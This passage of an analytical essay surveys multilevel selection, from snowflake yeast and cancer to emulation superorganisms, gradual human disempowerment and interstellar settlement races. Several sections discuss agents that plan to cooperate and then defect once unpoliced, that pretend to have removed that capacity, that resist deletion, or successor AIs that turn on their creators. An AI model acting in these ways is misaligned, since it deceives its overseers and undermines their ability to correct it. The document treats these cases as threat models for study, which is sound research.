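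Fair division of genes has a similar effect inside the cell. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of a gene normally have an equal chance of being included, so neither copy can gain at the other's expense, and a gene usually spreads only by helping the body. Honeybees limit conflict partly through policing. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers eat most of them, so a worker gains little by competing with the queen.

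Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, produced the first steps of a transition to multicellular life in the laboratory. They grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast and started each day's culture with only the cells that had sunk to the bottom of the previous one. This favored clumps of cells, which sink faster than single cells. At first they let the cultures stand for 45 minutes, but after a week they spun samples in a centrifuge for ten seconds instead. After 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. The clusters were 34% fitter than single cells under this selection, and probably about 10% less fit without it.

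Snowflake yeast clusters form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, so each cluster is a clone. Under later rounds of selection, large clusters evolved higher rates of programmed cell death, and the dead cells acted as weak links where small pieces could break off and found new clusters. Selection can favour this kind of death only because the surviving cells carry the same genes. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* notes that a single mutation can produce this way of growing and that the clusters, being clones, need no special defence against cheats.

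Eleven years later, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, tested whether being a clone makes the difference. They compared 20 populations of snowflake yeast with 20 of "floc" yeast, whose separate cells clump together and can form mixed groups. They selected both for fast growth and fast sinking for 24 weeks, then made them compete with their ancestors. The snowflake yeast had gained 28% in the sinking stage and 5.5% in growth. The floc yeast had gained 24% in growth but had no measurable advantage in sinking, even though on its own it now sank twelve times as fast as before.

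This is probably because the improved floc cells clumped almost indiscriminately and carried their competitors down with them. On a scale where 0 means random grouping and 1 means every group is a clone, the floc groups scored 0.06. Selection had therefore acted mainly on cells in the floc yeast and mainly on groups in the snowflake yeast. But because the snowflake groups were clones, a useful mutation stayed confined to a few clusters and could more easily be lost by chance.

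### Failures of suppression

Cancer is the best-known case of parts competing inside a whole. A line of cells escapes the controls on growth and multiplies, harming its neighbours. Selection inside the body favours the faster-dividing cells even though they will almost always die with the body. Success at the lower level can therefore destroy the higher level it depends on, and evolution has no foresight to prevent this.

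Selfish genetic elements get into more than their fair share of offspring. One such element spreads through flour beetle populations at a rate proportional to the strength of its effect, according to *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*. In house mice, a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype enters most of a male carrier's offspring instead of half, although males with two copies are often sterile. Richard Lewontin argued in 1962 that small groups of mice died out when the element became too common in them, and that this kept it rarer than its advantage inside each mouse would predict. If he was right, selection acted on genes, mice and groups of mice at once, and selection among groups limited the spread of an element that selection among genes favored.

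Suppression can also remain partial for a long time. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* repeated the sinking experiment with a distantly related yeast. Clusters evolved in all ten populations within ten rounds, but single cells persisted, benefiting from the clusters without joining them.

### War and the growth of states

Human societies have institutions that burden the people who maintain them but help the society hold together, such as taxation, bureaucracy and religions that unite strangers. Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and two colleagues proposed in 2013 that war between societies selected for such institutions. Their simulation divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres across and ran from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each square with farming began as its own small society. Societies tended to lose these institutions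 over time, and large ones without them broke apart. Conquest spread the institutions, because victors sometimes imposed their culture on the defeated.

In the simulation, military technology based on the horse, such as chariots and cavalry, spread outward from the Eurasian steppe and made war more intense wherever it arrived. Turchin's group compared the results with a record of where large states had existed. The model explained 65% of the variation, but only 16% when the spread of military technology was left out.

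The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it does not establish that war was the cause. Trade and ideas also travelled along the steppe and could have helped states form in the same places. A 2022 test by Turchin and other colleagues addressed part of this objection by comparing 17 possible causes of social complexity using a large historical database. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, particularly iron weapons and cavalry.

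Other critics object to calling the process "selection" at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2012 that societies do not copy themselves as genes do, and that people design new institutions on purpose. In his view, "group selection" adds little to ordinary history. He also doubted that war makes people willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, since armies have often relied on coercion. This second objection would do little to weaken Turchin's model, because conscription is itself an institution that can help one society beat another. But a state can win wars by exploiting its members, so its success is not evidence that they are better off.

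The process may also be slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often whole groups broke up or died out. Between about 2% and 31% of groups did so per generation, depending on the region. At those rates a beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rivals. That is too slow to explain much of recorded history, but a civilisation that lasts for millions of years would have enough time. Imitation can be faster, since a society can copy a successful neighbour's institutions without a conquest.

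### What carries over to designed agents

The Price equation applies to designed agents as well as to yeast. Gardner stresses that selection occurs even without a shortage of resources if some lineages grow faster than others. If software agents work in competing firms, an agent that diverts computing power to itself may prosper within its firm while the firm falls behind its competitors. Designed agents could differ from cells mainly in how well they can suppress such conflict.

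Foresight is one difference. Members of a losing group can see why it is losing and change their behaviour together, so cooperation can increase inside a group without selection. People can also choose the level at which selection acts, as Muir did with hens. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* makes this case for human organisations. If rewards go to successful groups rather than individuals, each member's success depends on the others', and habits that help the group tend to spread even if nobody understands why. But foresight also helps cheats, because an intelligent agent could plan to cooperate for years and defect when nobody could stop it. Cancer cells can also lie dormant for years and grow again when the immune system weakens, but they do not plan this.

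Contracts let strangers cooperate without the shared genes that make a body's cells cooperate. But a contract is a form of policing, and it works only if someone can detect and punish a breach. Courts do this within a state, while competing states have no equivalent above them, so conflict at the highest level is the hardest to suppress with contracts.

Copying could give designed agents the advantage that snowflake yeast has. A thousand copies of one mind start with the same goals, so some writers expect such groups to become superorganisms, whose members serve the whole so fully that it acts as one agent. But the copies would diverge as each learned different things, and a copy that became less willing to cooperate could exploit the rest, even if nothing else about it had changed. One remedy would be to delete the copies at intervals and start again from the stored original, which would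 work like the single-cell bottleneck. Assadi mentions a milder version, in which AI systems whose goals had drifted could be reset to an earlier state. With resetting, the group would lose some of what its members had learned, and any flaw in the original would be present in every copy.

Self-modification has no close parallel in biology, because no cell can decide which traits to pass on. An agent that could edit its own mind might remove its ability to defect, and a group of such agents would need no policing. But an agent might also pretend to have removed the ability, or restore it later. How much self-modification helps keep the peace therefore depends on whether agents can inspect one another's minds and trust what they find.

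## What conflicts are expected between one level of future agents and the next?

Future agents may have parts that someone can buy, copy, test and delete, which would create new forms of the old conflict between parts and wholes. Writers on the far future have described these conflicts at several levels, from the faculties of a single mind to rival powers.

### Minds and their modules

Bostrom starts with the parts of a single mind. He supposes that neuroscientists learn to isolate the faculties of emulated minds, such as skill with numbers or words, and to connect modules taken from different minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more. An emulation might then stop doing its own arithmetic because a specialist firm does it more cheaply. Later it might also buy its language skills, and finally an "executive" module that examines its goals and makes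 its decisions.

Some emulations would rather keep their faculties than outsource them. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans, and expects emulations that outsource more to outcompete them. Each function an emulation buys from a module makes it more competitive but replaces part of its mind, so modules could displace emulations without attacking them. In the end the economy might consist of modules and vast colonies of modules, with nothing like a human mind left.

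Bostrom calls the winners "mindless outsourcers" and thinks their world could be rich and advanced but have no value. People usually value a firm or a state only for what it does for its members, since it has no experiences of its own, and a surgeon who cuts out a diseased part of a brain does not wrong that part. If only whole minds are conscious, a world of smaller modules and larger organisations would contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom objects to the loss of consciousness and would not mind if conscious machines took over from biological humans.

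The scenario fails if modules work well only when they are closely fitted to one another. Economists who follow Ronald Coase explain the size of firms similarly. A firm does a job itself when dealing with outside suppliers would cost more than it saves. Minds of roughly human size might survive for the same reason. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds evolved within the limits of neurons, and engineers who could copy modules and link them at high speed would not face those limits.

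Faculties that look useless might also survive because they impress others. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and people may dance, joke and write poetry partly to display qualities that are hard to observe. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that we can rely on this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying would not need mates. Auditors could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities using fewer resources. The displays that remained might be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

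### Copies of one mind

Although outsourcing would break minds into parts, copying could join many minds into one agent. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly die for the group.

Much of the advantage comes from copying and deleting workers freely. A superorganism would save each emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best, rested and free of distraction. For each short task, the group would start a copy from that state and delete the copy when the work was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer task, one copy could study the material first, and the group could then save that copy's state and start the other copies from it.

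An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion when its hour of work ended, so its employer would have to guard it. Copies that accept deletion would not need guarding, and they would also make drastic experiments possible. A group could teach a million copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could also alter copies' software to imitate drugs or brain surgery, which would damage most of them and improve a few.

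Saved states also help with trust. An employer cannot see directly whether a human worker is loyal, and a loyal worker may change. A superorganism could put copies of one saved state through staged situations, inspect their software and reject the state if any copy proved disloyal. Every later copy would start with the motives the superorganism had tested, and deleting each copy after a limited time would prevent its values from drifting. The superorganism could have any number of workers with the same known loyalties, who could cooperate without courts or contracts.

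This loyalty would also let firms earn back what they spend on costly experiments, because members of a superorganism would refrain from making extra copies of themselves. If an improved emulation instead copied itself as often as it could, wages for its work would fall to the cost of running it, and the firm would earn little from the improvement. Patents would be hard to enforce, since emulation labour would be a very large share of business costs and the rewards for piracy would be huge.

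Shulman expects these advantages to let superorganisms dominate through competition. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, someone gains by making another copy, so wages and hardware costs converge. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns 100 a day and pays 100 for hardware. A superorganism whose members do 10% more work on the same hardware can pay up to 110 for each member. Once it bids the price above 100, the ordinary emulation can no longer afford its hardware.

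Few people today would agree to be deleted every hour, but a few willing minds would be enough because they could be copied. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a day. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it as a soldier does.

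The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that copies will share a purpose because they share an origin. Copies of one mind do not automatically cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had populations of AI agents play a repeated game where individual and common interests conflicted, and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time across generations. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini often fell below 60%. Nobody had selected these models for self-sacrifice, so the result does not refute Shulman, but it suggests that cooperation depends heavily on which mind the group copies.

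Testing would also have to continue for as long as the group kept learning. Each time it saved a new state after a period of study, it would risk saving a change in motives too. If the tests missed that change, deletion and restoration would preserve it.

Superorganisms might have little use for friendship between different minds. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren Millidge (2026) suggests that competition among AIs might preserve some human values, but a commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk doubts that affection, love and play would be among them. An AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself, and those copies can seek more resources without needing allies.

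### Institutions and their members

Shulman points out that copies of an agent in one tested state could fill a whole army, civil service and police force, with perhaps one officer for every other resident. A government staffed this way could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and would no longer need its people's cooperation to do either.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument of this kind about AI. States and economies serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens' work and often pay less attention to their wishes. Rulers also have to fear that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AIs can do all this work, people may still vote and choose what to buy, but lose the influence that came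 from being needed. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because firms and states that replace people will tend to outcompete those that do not.

David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that competition between states may have helped to produce democracy. On this view, countries gained an advantage by treating their people well, and they could lose that advantage once people stopped being useful. Wiblin raised the objection that if people own and operate all the AIs, the profits still go to people.

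Tom Davidson develops this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would lose their wages but keep their capital, and AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, copying AIs might drive those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax them. Davidson grants that most people own little capital and that states would have less reason to look after them, so he expects power to concentrate in a small group. He doubts that this group would lose power too, provided its AIs were well aligned with it. A few dozen leaders of states and AI companies could agree to slow down, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger. He guesses that all humans losing power in such a world is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

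Davidson's reply limits the claim more than it refutes it. Institutions would still no longer depend on the many people without capital. Owners would also rely on courts and police to enforce their claims, and formal authority can outlast real power. British ministers, for example, still govern in the King's name. But British kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which suggests that people who hold power usually fight to keep it.

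Davidson also makes the strongest case he can for the opposite conclusion. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people gain an edge by using AIs that spend part of their time pursuing their own goals. Those who profit come to believe this is acceptable, and they prefer AIs that play down the dangers. People who object deploy fewer AIs, so their share of the economy shrinks. Selection acts on people's beliefs in this scenario, and no leader has to choose the outcome.

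Other replies rely on political institutions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company through which AIs could hold property, answers that humans would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might discourage work less among AIs than among people, since AIs may have no clear sense of leisure. This reply assumes that votes would still have force, which is the point in dispute. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) instead criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress will continue uninterrupted and for saying too little about the society in which it happens.

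In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht compares three views of what would happen after full automation. In the most pessimistic, welfare and democracy depend on bargaining power and would vanish once workers could no longer strike. The most optimistic expects people to still be provided for, because charity and redistribution have long been rising and AI would make a good life very cheap. Leicht prefers a middle view, in which institutions would keep working for some time out of habit, but the few who still held power would gradually stop seeing others as people like themselves. He argues that low cost would not protect welfare payments, since the United States recently cut foreign aid that was cheap and had large reported benefits. By the time institutions had decayed, people would lack the bargaining power to restore them.

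Dependence is therefore less important than whether people can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People often delegate decisions but keep the power to change goals and rules. Kulveit's group gives good reasons to expect that power to weaken, but the claim that people could never recover it needs more support.

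### Predecessors and successors

Agents may also fear the more capable agents they create. People who worry about advanced AI usually argue that a very capable system can have almost any goal, that most goals give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and that giving it the goals one wants is hard. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, observes that these arguments also apply when the creator is an AI. For example, an AI that makes paperclips might build a stronger AI to collect steel, which might then dismantle the hardware the first AI runs on.

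Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor will be a more capable competitor for the same steel. The first AI could merge its interests with the successor's, either by making both serve a single goal with a single score or by rewriting its own code. This removes the conflict over final goals, but Salib thinks most of the difficulty remains, because an AI works out many of its intermediate aims as it learns and its creator does not set them directly.

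A creator could also try to bind its successor. Bostrom's "safety pacts", for example, would let trusted friends or an earlier copy of an agent reverse a change in its mind. These overseers might have authority to act only within a fixed period after the change. But as Salib points out, a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. The overseers would therefore have to notice the change while they could still overpower the successor.

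Carlsmith considers the harshest option, suppression, which means preventing more competitive value systems from arising or stopping them before they grow strong enough to win. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Cronus caught every child except Zeus, who escaped and defeated him. Carlsmith finds suppression frightening, though he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition.

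Salib also suggests that AIs might refuse to build better successors at all. An AI that could improve itself before it understood the danger would go ahead, but one that understood the danger first would wait until it knew how to align the improved version. Salib thinks AIs are more likely to understand the danger first, because roughly human intelligence is enough to see it, while humans still find alignment difficult. He also cites work in game theory suggesting that AIs could cooperate more easily than humans to avoid an arms race.

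A single agent could undo such a refusal. Carlsmith notes that some agents may care little about value drift and so save the resources others would spend preventing it. If 99 agents held back and one did not mind what its successors wanted, that agent's lineage could overtake the rest. Competition between lineages could then favour the agents least concerned with passing on their own values.

### Why selection returns one level up

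An emulation can keep its faculties, a state can protect its workers and an AI can refuse to build a successor, but none of them can make its rivals do the same. For this reason, Bostrom expected selection to resume between states if one of them taxed nonstop work and its neighbours did not.

Fast growth would make the process quick. Shulman mentions emulation economies that double every few weeks. If an unrestrained power's economy doubles every three weeks and a restrained one's every four, the ratio between them doubles every twelve weeks. If they start equal, the unrestrained economy is about 20 times as large after one year and more than 400 times after two.

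The argument has three premises. The power must have outside rivals, its restraint must make it less competitive, and its holdings must be insecure.

Selection among powers requires rivals. A singleton would have none, and a very isolated power might never meet any. If rivals accepted restraints that burdened them equally, none would gain an advantage over the others. But competition could continue within a power. Carlsmith points out that selection happens at many levels at once, and asks whether a world order would have to stop all of it.

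Restraining its members can make a power less competitive, but Bostrom makes an exception for policies that maximise total output. Laws against theft limit competition between citizens and make the country richer, just as breeding less aggressive hens raised egg production. Selection among powers would favour such restraints and penalise those that protect leisure, art or inefficient minds. The winning power might therefore be very peaceful internally but have lost most of what Bostrom values.

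A power that spends a constant share of its output on such things may grow more slowly forever. But if it sets aside a fixed amount equal to 1% of its present economy, that amount will be only about 0.001% of its economy after ten doublings. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a way of life that is meant to spread than to a reserve that stays the same size.

The conclusion would be weaker still if powers could defend what they have. A power that can do so will survive and keep its policy, even if faster-growing rivals reduce its share of the world.

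Shulman gives a reason to doubt that nuclear deterrence would provide this security. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one a superorganism and the other made up of individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own inhabitants in retaliation. Each individual would face a 90% chance of death, but for the superorganism the loss would be no worse than the ordinary deletion and replacement of members, because it could run new copies on hardware built from the spoils of war. However, a superorganism would also lose much of its industry, and a third power could attack while it was weak, so deterrence would fail only if the spoils outweighed those losses.

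### Giving up restraint before defeat

A power might abandon its restraint long before a rival could defeat it. Bostrom expects that powers able to foresee their decline may cut back on activities they value to keep up. Shulman expects that nations might drop their rules on emulations once a less regulated country began to pull ahead. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect in the economy, where firms stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace.

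Competitive pressure causes these changes through what leaders expect, before anyone has lost out and so before selection can act. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where adaptation is impossible. Foresight speeds up a process that might otherwise take centuries, and it makes the outcome depend on beliefs as well as facts. If leaders wrongly believed that their holdings were insecure, they might give up policies that they could have kept indefinitely.

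## What happens when expanding civilisations compete for space?

A power that could hold its territory against any rival would have little need to give up what it values to keep pace. Whether it could hold that territory depends on distance, travel times and weapons. Physics also affects how much a power would gain by rushing to claim unowned places. Even if settlers were almost impossible to evict from a star, they might still have to race others to reach it.

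### The race for unclaimed stars

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* is the best-known model of the race. It treats space as a near-empty desert with scattered "oases", such as stars, where useful matter and energy collect. A colony begins when a seed lands at an oasis and starts turning local material into an economy. Once the colony has grown enough, it builds and launches seeds towards oases further out. Many seeds fail on the way because they break down or hit dust.

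Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks these rights would be especially hard to enforce against settlers travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A government at home would learn of a violation years late and would then have to catch settlers who were still moving away.

Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that a government would have only a limited time to impose rules on settlers. While the economy and technology around the home star are still advancing rapidly, a later and richer expedition can overrun settlers who break the rules. Once growth slows, later expeditions lose that advantage. If enough settlers with different aims have left by then, nobody behind them can control them.

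The main quantity in the model is G, the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver intact to the next destination:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

Here x is the distance a seed flies and v is its speed, so x/v is the flight time. T is the length of a generation, from one landing to the next, so the colony has T − x/v years to grow before it launches. R is the stock of resources it has left at launch, after building its launching equipment. C is the amount of resources each additional seed takes, so the colony launches R/C seeds. A is the number of seeds that must set out for one, on average, to survive the flight, and it rises with distance. Both C and A depend on a seed's speed and its "hardness", or resistance to damage.

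The wave of settlement advances by x each generation, so its speed is x/T. Settlers at the leading edge follow whatever strategy maximises x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. A lineage with G below 1 would die out, while one with G above 1 could trade some surplus offspring for speed, by launching earlier or flying further, and pull ahead.

As an invented example, suppose each colony grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds at a tenth of the speed of light. If the seeds fly 10 light years and one in a hundred survives, G is 10, and the wave advances 10 light years every 200 years, or 5% of the speed of light. If they fly 15 light years at the same risk per light year, only one in a thousand survives and G falls to 1, but the wave advances 15 light years every 250 years, or 6% of the speed of light. After 100,000 years the second lineage is 1,000 light years ahead of the first and has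 first choice of the oases there.

At a stable frontier, losses in flight cancel growth on the ground, so on average only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another, whether the oasis launches ten or ten trillion. Most wild plants reproduce in the same way.

The same reasoning makes hardness very valuable. If a lineage would need a trillion ordinary seeds for one to get through, it would need only a million seeds that were twice as hard. The reasoning also implies that colonies should not launch seeds until their growth begins to slow, at least when the risk per light year is constant. Hanson suggests that our descendants might therefore not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slows here.

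This outcome can arise without any settler wanting it. Settlers who spend resources on comfort, or on caring for an oasis they are about to leave, fall behind. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier descends from settlers who did neither.

### Settlers who fall behind

Lineages stay at the very front by luck, and most eventually drop back. In a steadily moving wave, each generation falls further behind on average, waits longer before launching, and finds more of the good oases taken. Most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind the frontier, so how settlers behave there matters more to the long-run future than how the leaders behave.

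In the 1998 paper, Hanson assumed that settlers who fall behind keep the preferences of their ancestors. They would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations, and would ignore any resource that could not support rapid growth. He compared the wave of settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. This would explain how settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left so much starlight and gas unused.

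Ten years later Hanson described the interior differently. A lineage can remain competitive even if it occasionally leaves a tiny part of its capital with colonists who have quit the race. These colonists would develop their own oasis, fill any empty ones nearby and keep later arrivals out. Competition selects only weakly against leaving them behind, so Hanson thinks their way of life could be somewhat arbitrary.

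This change weakens the most pessimistic reading of the model. Selection would determine how the frontier behaves, but most of the settled volume could belong to people whose aims had little to do with winning. Those people would still descend from frontier settlers, and a lineage that had put speed first for thousands of generations might have few other values left to pass on.

Selection could also act on groups of colonies. Hanson suggests that an intense race might favour cooperative "threads", in which related colonies exclude outsiders and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads would then compete with one another, and those that wasted fewer seeds would gradually take over more of the frontier.

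### What the model assumes

Hanson's result depends on several conditions:

- Settlers have different aims, pass them on to their colonies and are free to act on them.
- The wave lasts for enough generations for the fastest strategy to win.
- Nobody can enforce claims to empty oases or punish settlers at the frontier.
- Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has roughly the same technology.
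- Nothing travels faster than light, and seeds cannot reliably cross a million light years in one flight, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often.
- Neighbouring oases gain little by developing their resources together.

Hanson saw at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. That is a modest claim, though other writers often treat his model as the default outcome of uncontrolled settlement. He also omitted slower waves that might follow the first and use what it had left unused. A second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach less than half its volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

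The assumption about generations is probably the most vulnerable. The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light years across. Settlers making flights of 50 light years would cross it in 2,000 generations, roughly enough for even a 1% advantage to make a very rare type common. If they could cross it in one or two flights, selection would have almost no generations in which to act.

### Settlement in a few long flights

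Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described settlement of this kind in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In their scenario, a civilisation uses a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe builds more probes on arrival, and these settle the galaxy's stars. The process takes only a few generations of probes, so the values of whoever launches the first ones are much more likely to last.

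The paper showed that this was physically possible but did not look for the fastest way to do it. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, took up that question for a technologically mature civilisation able to turn matter entirely into energy. It must divide its mass between building probes and accelerating them. If it uses a fraction f for the probes and converts the rest to energy, they reach a speed of c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light.

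| Share of mass built into probes | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Time to travel 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.436 | 229,400 years |
| 50% | 0.866 | 115,500 years |
| 27% | 0.963 | 103,900 years |
| 10% | 0.995 | 100,500 years |
| 1% | 0.99995 | 100,005 years |

Shortening the journey soon means sending far fewer probes. Going from the second row to the fourth cuts the travel time by about 13% but leaves enough mass for only a fifth as many probes. In Sandberg's paper, the 27% row is roughly the largest share that a civilisation can build into probes if it wants them to reach every destination at the same moment, with the most distant probes travelling at almost the speed of light.

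Higher speeds also bring other difficulties. A probe that brakes with its own engine has to carry the fuel. Even with a perfect engine that emits only light, delivering one kilogram requires launching 3.7 kilograms at 87% of light speed and 20 kilograms at 99.5%. Dust grains hit harder, and the thin gas between the stars acts like a beam of radiation, delivering about 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front at 87% of light speed. A heavier probe can survive larger grains, but ordinary matter eventually melts.

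Sandberg's totals are small compared with what a civilisation could reach. By his formula, the mass of one solar system is enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (The paper's printed figure is ten times lower, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) In earlier proposals, the payload of a single probe ranged from less than a microgram to 500 tonnes.

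Stopping on the way can still let a probe travel farther, and the stops restore some of the generations that long flights remove. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light would eventually get about 4 billion light years from home, or about 7.5 billion if it stopped every billion years to refuel and accelerate again. But even a journey with ten stops has far fewer generations than Hanson's model requires.

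### Rivals who leave from the same place

If two groups from one civilisation race for the same targets and know each other's plans, the richer group wins everywhere by sending the same probes to the same places a little faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one could then concentrate on those targets too. Surprise is therefore the poorer group's best chance, which gives it a reason to launch early and in secret.

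Others may do better to wait. Over a billion light years, travelling one part in a billion faster makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg infers that rational competitors might wait until technology had matured. This would give people time to agree on rules before anyone left, although a group that expected to lose under those rules would be tempted to leave first.

A civilisation can also win a race to a distant target by gathering nearby resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group uses 80% of a solar system to reach a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The second group has fewer resources and would need 361 years if it left immediately. If it instead gathers material from nearby stars for 7 to 40 years, it can build faster probes and get there first, in as little as 214 years. Sandberg calls the first group's failure to do the same a major strategic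 mistake.

### How much would a race waste?

Settlers racing across the galaxy could burn only a very small fraction of what they found. Hanson's title suggests that they would burn most of it, but his paper does not estimate the fraction. Suppose the race lasts 200,000 years and its participants use all the starlight emitted in that time. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so they would use only 0.002% of the light it will ever give off. That light comes from a small part of the star's mass, so they would consume only about one part in 75 million of its total mass-energy.

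Settlers able to convert matter directly into energy could use far more energy, but it would add little to their speed. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%, and saves roughly 900 years on a 100,000-year journey. Sandberg concludes that powering a fast expansion would use a very small share of the resources within reach.

Sandberg makes exceptions for flights so dangerous that settlers must send enormous numbers of probes, and for rivals who have already reached the maximum speed. Such rivals can improve their chances only by sending more probes, which he compares to buying lottery tickets.

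The second exception could use up a lot of resources. In a simple example, two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for another of equal value. Each wins a share of it equal to its share of their total spending, which economists call a rent-seeking contest. The best strategy for each is to spend half of everything it owns. They then divide the new galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had spent anything, but they have used up half of the first galaxy. With ten equal rivals, total spending rises to 90% of the prize's value.

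This calculation assumes that more spending always wins more territory. That assumption fails if the first probe to arrive can secure a star, because a thousand later probes are then worthless. The amount wasted therefore depends less on the energy needed for high speeds than on whether later arrivals can displace earlier ones by outnumbering them.

Competition might also waste resources by leading civilisations to use them too early. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, had argued that a civilisation could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool. On that view, even a race that itself consumed little would be a disaster if it led people to use their resources early. Hanson and two physicists, Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, disputed the figure in 2019. They pointed out that a computer need not release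 its waste heat into the background of space, since the present universe has many other places to put it.

Unlike agents with locust-like values, who want only to expand, agents who want resources for other purposes have a reason to limit the waste from racing, and they might agree to do so before they set out. Shulman has replied that patient settlers could race just as hard and use the resources later.

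### Is occupied territory easy to defend?

The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to take something by force with those needed to hold it. Hanson and Sandberg both assume that it strongly favours defenders in deep space. Hanson thinks even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would use in a serious attempt to take it. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving a successful invader poorer than before.

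In the essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge asks how worried a civilisation that had settled its own galaxy should be about hostile aliens or rogue AIs in others. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points. But much of his case follows from simple calculations, which can be done separately for light beams, missiles and invasion fleets.

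A laser gives no warning, because its light arrives as soon as any news of the attack could. But the attacker has to aim using old information. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so an attacker there would see our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. A habitat that had changed its velocity by only one kilometre per second in that time could be 17 light years from where the attacker expected it. Stars and planets move much more predictably and would be easier to hit.

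A missile can correct its course as it approaches, but it travels more slowly than light, so defenders who saw its launch would have time to prepare. For a missile launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed, they would have about 280,000 years. They could deflect it instead of destroying it. Changing its sideways velocity by one metre per second a year before impact would move it off target by more than twice the width of the Earth, although the missile might steer back if it still had fuel.

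An invasion fleet has to carry fuel for braking, and its engine exhaust would be visible for a long time as it slowed down. For fusion rockets travelling at 87% of light speed, Sandberg's formula gives a launch mass of about 64,000 tonnes for each tonne delivered. The surviving ships would then face an enemy with the industry of a whole galaxy.

These advantages shrink over shorter distances. A missile fired from a star 10 light years away would arrive 37 days after the light from its launch if it travelled at 99% of light speed, and less than four days after it at 99.9%. Powers in neighbouring star systems would therefore be much less secure than powers in neighbouring galaxies. Defence could also reduce output, on top of the resources spent on weapons. If the most productive structures are large and stay near stars, people who lived in scattered, moving habitats for safety would produce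 less.

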